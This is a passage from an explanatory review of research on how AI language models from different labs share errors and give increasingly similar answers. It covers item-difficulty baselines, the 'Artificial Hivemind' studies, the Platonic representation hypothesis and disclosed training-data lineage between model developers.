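A mistake in the answer key would also make every model fail at once. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were marked wrong for giving the same answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. A case-by-case check found that two of the six were grading errors, because the models' answer was correct but in a different format. Two others showed shared, though fairly mild, habits. On one, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole when the key gave it per gram. On the other, all four named the right molecule but left out the same details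 of its three-dimensional arrangement.

The same four models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems. This is compatible with Chen's 17 problems, because 67 models can all get a problem wrong by giving different wrong answers, and anyone comparing those answers would notice that they differ.

Bad answer keys explain little of the shared error in at least one other case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers small models' rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.59, with no detectable increase in similarity when the models came from the same family. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

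Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on leading models in science, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. They asked experts to break real research projects into typical tasks, or scenarios, and drew 1,125 questions from them. They compared GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each from a different company. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across scenarios was above 0.8.

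That figure compares scores on whole types of task, so it doesn't show whether models miss the same questions. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum. If other models also score much lower on the second task, their scores will rise and fall together whether or not they miss the same questions. All four models did make the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, which is more direct evidence of shared error. Song and colleagues suggest that similar pretraining data and objectives are the likely reason, but they did not test this.

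### How much a forecasting correlation of 0.77 tells us

Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting study mentioned at the start, concludes more boldly that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro behave like "a single oracle with noise". Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The models date from 2024 or so, and some had probably seen the outcomes of old questions in training, so Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. Without those questions the average correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers don't explain the correlation.

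The number is much less striking than it looks, because the outcome that all the errors share can produce it alone. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and name independent random numbers averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If half of the questions turn out "yes", the outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's error, and the random number contributes only 0.0625. The correlation between their errors is then

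0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

Two people guessing blindly would therefore appear slightly more alike than the three models. Spiro compares 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on crowds, not from people answering these 568 questions.

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. GPT-4o overestimated it by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. More accurate forecasts were possible. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, where the human crowd's average squared error was about half that of the best model. However, the crowd had an advantage because it could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and its background description.

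Spiro also asked whether people had started to copy the models' errors. After the launch of ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but no clear effect remained once Spiro accounted for the forecasts' movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Before the launch, human biases across five topics were already similar to the models'. That comparison has only five data points, but it fits the idea that the models learned the same mistakes from human writing.

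Models can also be similar without all failing the same people. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 comparison of 50 models on six prediction tasks, found real similarity between models, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Even a single model's decisions varied somewhat with the wording of the prompt.

### Hard questions make independent models fail together

The main objection to most of these results concerns item difficulty. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan reanalyse the leaderboard data used by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan co-wrote *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

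A small example shows the problem. Two models are each right on 80% of questions. Half of the questions are easy, and both models always get them right. The other half are hard, and each model gets 60% of them right, independently of the other. Both models are then wrong on

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08,

or 8% of all questions. Anyone who knew only their overall accuracy would expect 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, although neither model has copied anything and neither one's result on a hard question tells us anything about the other's. A correction for accuracy alone doesn't help, because it has no term for how hard each question is. Error consistency, the measure that CAPA extends, also gives 0.25 here.

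To separate difficulty from likeness, Jo, Garg and Raghavan use item response theory, a method from educational testing. CAISI's estimate of how far DeepSeek trails the frontier used a simple form of it. Their version assumes that

chance that model j gets item i right = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and dᵢ sets how easy the item is, much as in CAISI's formula. The new term aᵢ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability.

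The next step is to subtract the predicted chance of a right answer from the actual result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If two models both do worse than predicted on the same questions, these differences will be correlated, and that correlation is the excess agreement. In the example, the prediction for a hard question is 0.6, so the difference is either +0.4 or −0.6. The two models' differences are unrelated, so the apparent correlation of 0.25 falls to zero.

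Jo, Garg and Raghavan treat each answer option as a separate item, so a model can succeed by choosing the right option or by avoiding a wrong one. Their difficulty values therefore also reflect how tempting each wrong answer is, which the random-choice baseline doesn't account for.

Four baselines for chance agreement were compared on two leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face. Two came from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues. The other two were a version of item response theory that treats every item as equally hard and the full version, which lets difficulty vary. Models agreed much more often than the first three baselines predicted, none of which accounts for differences in item difficulty. Under the full version, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Very little excess remained on HELM, which includes most of the well-known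 commercial models, but more remained on Hugging Face.

Goel and colleagues set difficulty aside as an explanation because they found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. That is some evidence that difficulty doesn't cause their capability trend, but it could still explain part of it. Weak models that mostly guess will fail more or less at random, while strong models fail mainly on hard questions, so strong models' failures will overlap more even if the models haven't influenced one another.

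### A baseline can explain too much

A baseline that accounts for difficulty is more realistic than one that doesn't, but there is no natural point at which to stop refining the baseline this way. Jo, Garg and Raghavan prove that for any pattern of agreement between AI models, there is a null model under which those AI models are independent.

To prove this, suppose each question has a hidden label that lists which models will get it right. Once the label is fixed, every model's result is certain, so the results can't be correlated. To match the observed results, each label only has to occur as often as its pattern of right and wrong answers. Two models need at most four labels (both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right), and m models need at most 2ᵐ. So even two exact copies of the same model count as independent under this null model.

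Such a list of labels is not a credible account of difficulty, but an analyst might be tempted by a less extreme version, giving each model one ability for mathematics and another for reading, then adding a third and a fourth. Each added ability can only reduce the agreement left to explain. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan added dimensions of ability in this way, the leftover correlations on both leaderboards moved towards zero.

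A null model that fits the data better is not necessarily the right one. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that analysts should choose the baseline from theory, by deciding which kinds of agreement are ordinary. They recommend trying several reasonable baselines and explaining any difference in the results. If the concern is copying between labs, agreement that comes from shared training data should count as part of the problem, and a baseline that includes it sets the expected level of agreement too high.

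### How a uniform group of models hides its likeness

Item response theory estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every lab's training data is wrong about a question, that question will look hard, even if it would be easy for a model with better data. This matters most when all the models in the sample are alike.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan demonstrated the effect with 57 small models that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests differed only in their settings and random starting points, so they should have made very similar mistakes. Yet when the analysis included only the forests, it found almost no excess agreement. The method had classed many people as either very easy or very hard to predict, so it attributed the forests' agreement to the difficulty of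 the cases instead of the similarity of the models.

The random forests' similarity appeared when the researchers added other kinds of models. A different method could handle some of the people who were "hard" for every random forest, so difficulty no longer explained the shared failures. Adding 25 artificial models that succeeded or failed at random made the contrast even clearer. OpenAI's models on HELM showed the same pattern. They seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity emerged only as models from other companies were added.

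The near-absence of excess agreement on HELM thus has two possible explanations. The models may be close to independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that the method attributes their shared weaknesses to difficulty. Jo, Garg and Raghavan can't tell which is right. They find the second plausible partly on the grounds that HELM contains only closed models. But HELM also includes open-weight models from Meta and others, as they note elsewhere in the paper, so it is less uniform than they claim here.

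The result was clearer in the Hugging Face data. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan allowed for two kinds of ability, the models fell into two clusters. These didn't correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects, but lined up better with who had contributed the models and which family they belonged to. The researchers conclude that this leaderboard does contain some real monoculture.

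The evidence is therefore weakest for the companies that matter most. The Hugging Face leaderboard holds hundreds of open-weight models, many openly adapted from one another, so shared ancestry is expected there. The leading closed models are few and probably quite similar in training, and the method is least able to detect similarity under those conditions.

### Whether a different model would help

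When two models fail together, the harm to someone who relies on both is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether replacing one of them would help. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 8% of questions. If the hard half is hard for any model of that ability, replacing the second model with one from another lab will leave the figure at 8%. If it is hard only because both labs trained on the same poor sources, a model with different training might get 80% of the hard questions right, which would reduce joint failure to 4%.

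Comparing pairs of models from the same lab with pairs from different labs on the same questions partly controls for difficulty, because the questions are equally hard for both kinds of pair. Three studies from 2026, including Chen's, allow this comparison. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looked at models that judge which of two answers is better. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models would accept false claims. The figures below come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity.

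| Study | Models and task | Error correlation, same company or family | Error correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 15 current models, mix of older benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | 15 current models, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Frontier judge models | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open-weight models, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

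The error correlation between models from different companies or families is at most 0.1 lower than between models from the same one, and in one case it is no lower. The comparison is imperfect because one company often makes both large and small models, and Kim and colleagues found that models of different sizes are less alike. Still, most of the shared error evidently doesn't depend on having the same developer, so it must come from the difficulty of the questions or from something the developers have in common.

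Even a real drop in correlation may help the user little. Gorbett and colleagues split joint error into the same two parts as the formula for the two checkers. Among families with more than one model, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. Independent failures would have produced about half of this joint error, and changing family does not reduce that half. With a second type of probe, changing family brought no improvement. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

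One result in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests that difficulty does not fully explain shared errors. The errors of frontier judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with only 0.07 for a frontier judge and an open-weight judge. If the frontier judges failed together only because some comparisons are hard for every model, the open-weight judges should have failed on many of the same ones. The open-weight judges also shared more errors with one another than with the frontier judges, so their errors were not simply random. Different comparisons seem to be hard for each group, but the experiment does not show why. Adding weaker judges to a panel also did not always make its majority vote more accurate, even when their errors were more independent.

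## Are models' open-ended answers becoming more alike?

Models from different labs tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a poem or suggesting a business idea, even though these have no single correct answer. In most comparisons, the models' answers are more alike than people's. It is less clear whether they are becoming more alike, because different ways of measuring similarity give different results.

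### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Their collection, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 requests that people had sent to a chatbot and that allow many good answers, such as writing a motto or suggesting a smartwatch feature for older people. For the main tests, they chose 100 of these requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model, using settings that allow a lot of randomness.

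To compare so many texts, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The likeness of two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|).

Here x · y means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results, and |x| is the length of x. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some studies report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

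Individual models often gave similar answers to the same request, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to advertise a phone case, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Among the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

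### How much a similarity of 0.8 means

Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. In responses from the original study, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

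Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Instead of using embeddings, they had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. Of those from 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 81% used a river. Most answers therefore shared one metaphor, which makes them, if anything, more alike than the two clusters suggested. Time is an unusually strong example of this similarity, though, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

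People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also favour that metaphor. *Artificial Hivemind* includes no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Embeddings are also an imperfect guide to what readers consider similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with these ratings at only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence.

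The study then compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and form. The average embedding distance was 0.10 between two answers from the same model, 0.18 between answers from different models and 0.90 between randomly chosen answers. Switching models seems to change very little relative to the distance between random answers, though answers from different models were still about 75% further apart than repeated answers from one model. The models also differed clearly in how they opened and closed their answers and in how varied their vocabulary was.

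### Are models more alike than people?

Several studies have compared models' answers with people's, which *Artificial Hivemind* does not do. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that on standard creativity tests, answers from different models were much more alike than answers from different people, even after controlling for how the answers were structured.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, extended the comparison to 13 languages. They gave 23 open-weight models 390 requests that already had about three answers each from volunteers. The average similarity was 0.750 between models and 0.657 between people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the human average. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models, whose writing outside English often broke down into nonsense. Basque was the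 only language in which people's answers were more alike than models' answers, and it was one of the three languages the models were worst at translating into.

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the similarity scores. Davey and colleagues checked for this by cutting answers to 500 characters, and also tried other embedding models. But they ran these checks only on repeated answers from the same model, so the result for different models still depends on one embedding model and on texts of unequal length.

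In *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh (2026) avoided embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models named oak 95% of the time. When asked simply to pick a word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time.

For 20 of the categories, earlier research had recorded the first example that came to mind for American students around 2004. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average but only 36% of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, because two-thirds of the students named their own, the United States. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the gap larger in most categories.

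*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared models' judgement instead of their writing. It used passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. For each document, it asked 18 models to rank the sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each chose 14 shared about four, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared almost nine.

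Much of that overlap arises because everyone favours sentences of certain lengths and in certain positions. After subtracting this effect, Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that the median pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. Some of this gap is probably there because every model received the same instruction and the readers received none.

### Is the likeness growing?

The most direct study of the trend, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. It used the 100 requests from Infinity-Chat and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses of an ordinary object such as a shoe.

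They sorted the models into nine successive release periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period. For each pair of models they averaged the cosine distance over all the requests, then fitted a straight line,

average distance = α + β × release period,

where the periods are numbered from 1 to 9. A negative β means that models from different providers are getting closer. To stop providers with many models from dominating, they drew one model per provider in each period and fitted the line again, 1,000 times in all. The slope was negative every time.

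The size of the change depended heavily on the task. On the Alternate Uses Task, the distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat, a broader and more realistic set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025.

The larger fall may also exaggerate how much the ideas have converged. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into one vector and did not control for length. If newer models write longer lists that cover all the usual suggestions, their lists will look more alike even if each also contains something unusual. The study uses a single embedding model and one answer per model to each request. It includes few models from the earliest periods, which have the most influence on the trend line. It also can't detect hidden distillation, so in some pairs of models from "different providers", one model may have been trained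 on the other's outputs.

Models have become more alike on some measures and less alike on others. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 and also found that embedding distance between models fell. But models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Many of these measures concern form, such as headings and opening phrases, so the result doesn't contradict a convergence in overall meaning. Individual models became more repetitive over the same period, with less variation on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

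*The One-Word Census* scores each answer by its surprisal,

surprisal = −log₂(share of other models' answers that match it),

with a small adjustment for answers no other model gave. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3. Low scores therefore mean conventional answers. Across 58 models from six major providers, the correlation between release order and surprisal within each provider's line was −0.27, so newer models were somewhat more conventional. A result that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

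However, release order is confounded with model size. Google's line, for example, starts with a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later includes several smaller Flash models. When Parikh compared models only within the same size group, small or large, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

The trend also differed by provider. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba became more conventional. Anthropic's did too until Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional of all 105 models, but several later Claude models gave more unusual answers. Without Claude, the correlation is −0.40 even after separating models by size. Parikh warns against relying on that figure because he decided to leave Claude out only after seeing the data.

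Reasoning may account for some of the change over time. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Reasoning models became common only after late 2024, so newer models could appear more alike partly because they reason before answering.

The strongest sign that models' answers are becoming more alike comes from the sentence rankings. After correction for position and length, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, compared with 0.040 between two readers. Here too, newer models tended to be larger, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe could not separate the effect of size from that of release date. The smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did.

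Models' answers have probably become somewhat more alike in overall meaning since 2023, but the evidence doesn't show that they have converged steadily across all providers and all kinds of similarity.

### Shared taste and shared failure

*Artificial Hivemind* won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In the announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), co-author Yulia Tsvetkov said the convergence raised concerns about groupthink that could lead to "shared blind spots and correlated errors". That is possible, but the similarity scores don't test it, because the requests have no single right answer. If two models both answer "oak", neither answer is an error, and their agreement is very weak evidence that the same jailbreak would work on both.

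Two models can also favour different words and still share deeper weaknesses. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same pretrained model, yet V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in the census and V3.2 scored 3.23, making V3.2 the third most unusual of the 105 models. Any gap in their shared pretraining data could still remain in both.

The similarity is more useful as a hint that labs' training pushes models in the same direction. In Parikh's tests on open models, the largest shift towards the common answers came during post-training. Jiang and colleagues examined one possible cause, the reward models that score answers during training. The scores agreed less with human ratings when people considered the answers about equally good, so reward models may score some good answers higher than others for no good reason. This evidence is weak, because any correlation tends to shrink when the answers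 differ less in quality. But if several labs' reward models do share the same arbitrary preferences, training could spread a harmful habit as easily as a harmless one, such as writing about rivers.

Similar answers are a more direct problem when people use models to list possibilities, such as ways a new product might fail. Models often leave out answers that many people would give. Orange was the first fruit that came to mind for 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. At those rates, there is a 78% chance that at least one of ten people would name orange, but only about a 4% chance that it would appear in ten answers drawn at random from the models. If models overlook the same hazards, consulting several of them will do little to uncover those hazards.

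Asking models for originality only partly reduces the similarity of their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for unexpected metaphors made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and another 34% were rambutan.

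## Does copying cause the likeness, or would the models converge anyway?

Models from different labs would probably resemble one another even if the labs had never copied each other. They learn from similar text by similar methods, and as they become more accurate, more of their answers agree because more of them are right. Copying adds to this likeness, and researchers can sometimes trace it, but nobody has measured how much of the likeness comes from copying.

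### What each explanation predicts

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Copying between labs | A model becomes more like a particular rival after training on that rival's outputs, and picks up its oddities |
| The same web text | Models are already alike after pretraining, including in errors that are common online |
| The same architecture and training objective | Models of one design are alike even when they learn from different text |
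| The same benchmarks and rater preferences | Models become more alike during post-training, whoever supplied the data |
| One accurate picture of the world | Models become more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images |

These causes overlap, because recent web text includes other labs' chatbot answers.

Architecture seems to matter less than text, at least in small models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models on the same web text in the same order. Six were transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, and the rest used either the Mamba or RWKV design. From early in training, the probabilities the models gave to words in unfamiliar sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between designs.

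Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that language models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to its context. Models trained on a different text collection went through the same phases of learning. Two labs could therefore train on entirely different web pages and still build models that make similar predictions about ordinary English. This evidence is weaker for rare facts and hard questions, which make up very little of ordinary text.

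### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable models converge because they are all learning about the same world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, text and images are the shadows, and models trained on either recover a statistical model of the reality behind them.

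The hypothesis concerns representations, the lists of numbers that stand for inputs inside a model. Each model arranges its numbers differently, so Huh and colleagues asked instead whether two models agree about which inputs are similar. For each input x, they found the k nearest neighbours according to each model and calculated

alignment = average over x of |N₁(x) ∩ N₂(x)| / k,

where N₁(x) and N₂(x) are the two sets of neighbours and the bars count the inputs that appear in both. A score of 1 means that the models always pick the same neighbours.

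Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more closely aligned with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more closely aligned with vision models, even though they had learned from text alone. But the alignment score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment.

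Even without copying, general-purpose models may converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which leaves the models less room to differ. Larger models may also be more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions, which may steer large models towards the same one.

They also work out where convergence would end in an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. A model that learns which observations tend to occur together would end up with

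similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Because each picture corresponds to exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities.

Real data doesn't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and very hard to draw. People also write many falsehoods, and a model that learns which words go together will learn the popular ones too.

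The hypothesis therefore explains shared right answers better than shared mistakes. If strong models all approach one accurate picture, their remaining errors should differ from model to model. Huh and colleagues write that "each weak model is weak in its own way". They expect larger models to make fewer false statements if the training data is varied and complete enough. But Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Hard questions may explain some of that similarity, and so may gaps common to all the labs' data.

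Later work gives the hypothesis some support. *SharedSAE* (2026) searched four language models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept. Of 90 features, 88 stood for the same concept in all four. One feature made Google's Gemma 3 more likely to produce words such as "sedimentary" and Alibaba's Qwen3 more likely to produce the Chinese equivalents.

Researchers still dispute whether representations converge as a whole. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adjusted the similarity scores for chance. Nearest-neighbour similarity still rose with model size, but most of the rise disappeared on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the adjustment itself can remove the rise, because of how it handles comparing many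 layers and keeping the highest score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that models converge on how inputs relate to one another, both nearby and overall, but much less on the exact distances between them.

High similarity scores can also come from architecture alone. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Pretrained models' representations were also more alike on problems none of them solved (0.962) than on problems they all solved (0.827), which is hard to explain if the likeness comes from representing the world accurately.

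Models from different labs could also be alike because they learned from overlapping data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that most of the "independently trained" language models it compares draw on overlapping collections, including Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that researchers' shared goals and hardware make their models more alike, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

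### When in training does the likeness appear?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran the most direct test of when models' answers become similar. They used OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops both models, publishes a version of each after every stage of post-training. Each version answered each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times.

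After the first stage of training, which used worked examples, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was already 0.79 to 0.81 for the two OLMo models and 0.71 to 0.73 for the two Tülu models. Two more stages, one using preferences between answers and the other verifiable rewards, raised the averages to between 0.81 and 0.84. The requests with the most uniform answers after the first stage mostly still had the most uniform answers at the end.

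Fortier and colleagues conclude that most of the likeness is in place before preference training. This is a fair summary for OLMo but less so for Tülu, whose scores rose by almost 0.1 during preference training. Tülu's scores after the first stage were also about the same as those Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. Rater preferences may therefore still account for a good part of the likeness in some models.

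#### Teaching a format, then an idea

Fortier and colleagues next tested whether the worked examples create a model's preference for certain answers or reveal an existing one. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, straight after pretraining, on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a [something]", but none used the five test topics or the images that models usually produce for them.

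The model still most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its answers about hope were more varied. The most common image for each of the five topics made up 39% of answers on average.

Fortier and colleagues then added a single example for each topic and trained the model again. When the example used the image the model already used most often, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When the example used the sixth most common image, that image made up 1% to 12% of answers. The model did not adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all from one example. It adopted the sandwich image only when the training data contained five to seven copies.

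Fortier and colleagues infer that worked examples can amplify a model's preferences but not introduce new ones. The sandwich result suggests a weaker conclusion, since five to seven copies are less than 1% of about 1,000 training examples. A lab that distils from a rival's model may collect many thousands of answers, and any habit of that model will recur in them. The new model could well pick up such a habit, though a single odd answer would probably change little.

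#### The same test on pretrained models

Finally, Fortier and colleagues tested three models from different developers before any post-training. Such models continue a text instead of following instructions, so the prompts began with a phrase typical of a chatbot, "Sure! Happy to help." Each model then completed 100 metaphors per topic, and these were its most common choices:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | OLMo 3 7B (Ai2) | Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) |
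|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Pretraining alone can evidently give a model strong favourites. But a model that repeats itself doesn't necessarily agree with other labs' models. Two of Llama's answers about time would match at least 0.87², or 76%, of the time. One answer from Llama and one from OLMo would match at most

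0.87 × 0.15 + 0.13 × 0.85 = 0.24,

or 24% of the time, even if every answer outside each model's favourite were the other model's favourite.

After post-training, this difference seems to disappear. OLMo compared time to a river in the sample answers from every post-training stage, and Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90% of answers from 43 models. Post-training may therefore have made the labs' models more alike on this topic, although the prompts differed and there are few OLMo samples. This would fit Parikh's finding that the largest shift towards common answers came during post-training.

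The wording of the prompt also matters. Llama used a river metaphor 82% of the time when the prompt included three well-worn metaphors as examples, but 27% of the time when the examples were less conventional.

The experiments cover only open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the training experiments used only one 8-billion-parameter model and metaphors on five topics. Most of the measurements compare a single model's outputs with each other, and none measure factual mistakes. The models' pretraining data may also have included other chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because its pretraining data contained more such answers.

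### Borrowing that developers disclose

In open models, pretraining on human text is already hard to separate from copying other models. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used papers, data descriptions and code to trace the models and datasets behind four open releases, including OLMo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They verified 1,654 links, and 75% to 82% of each release's links led to another organisation's work.

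Only 28 links involved building directly on another model's parameters. In most of another 350 links, a model had generated, filtered or rewritten training data. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, rewrote some of the mathematics and code used in a late phase of OLMo 3's pretraining, so even the base model had learned from Qwen.

A few models are used for much of this work. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appeared 70 times as a generator, filter or judge, and DeepSeek-R1 appeared 43 times. Judges can spread preferences without supplying any text. For example, Qwen3-32B graded some of OLMo 3's answers during reinforcement learning, and Nvidia built a reward model for Nemotron 3 Super on a larger Qwen3 model.

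Developers don't always know which models produced their training data. The main paper for DR Tulu, another Ai2 model, names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but Adhikesaven and colleagues traced some of the data to a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

Developers also draw on the same benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appeared in 43 training links and 25 evaluation links. Training on material derived from the same test is another way models can become similar, even if their developers never use each other's outputs.

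These counts include only links that developers disclosed, and a link may reflect a large influence or a trivial one. The counts also leave out closed models such as Claude or GPT, whose developers disclose far less.

### Detecting a model's teacher

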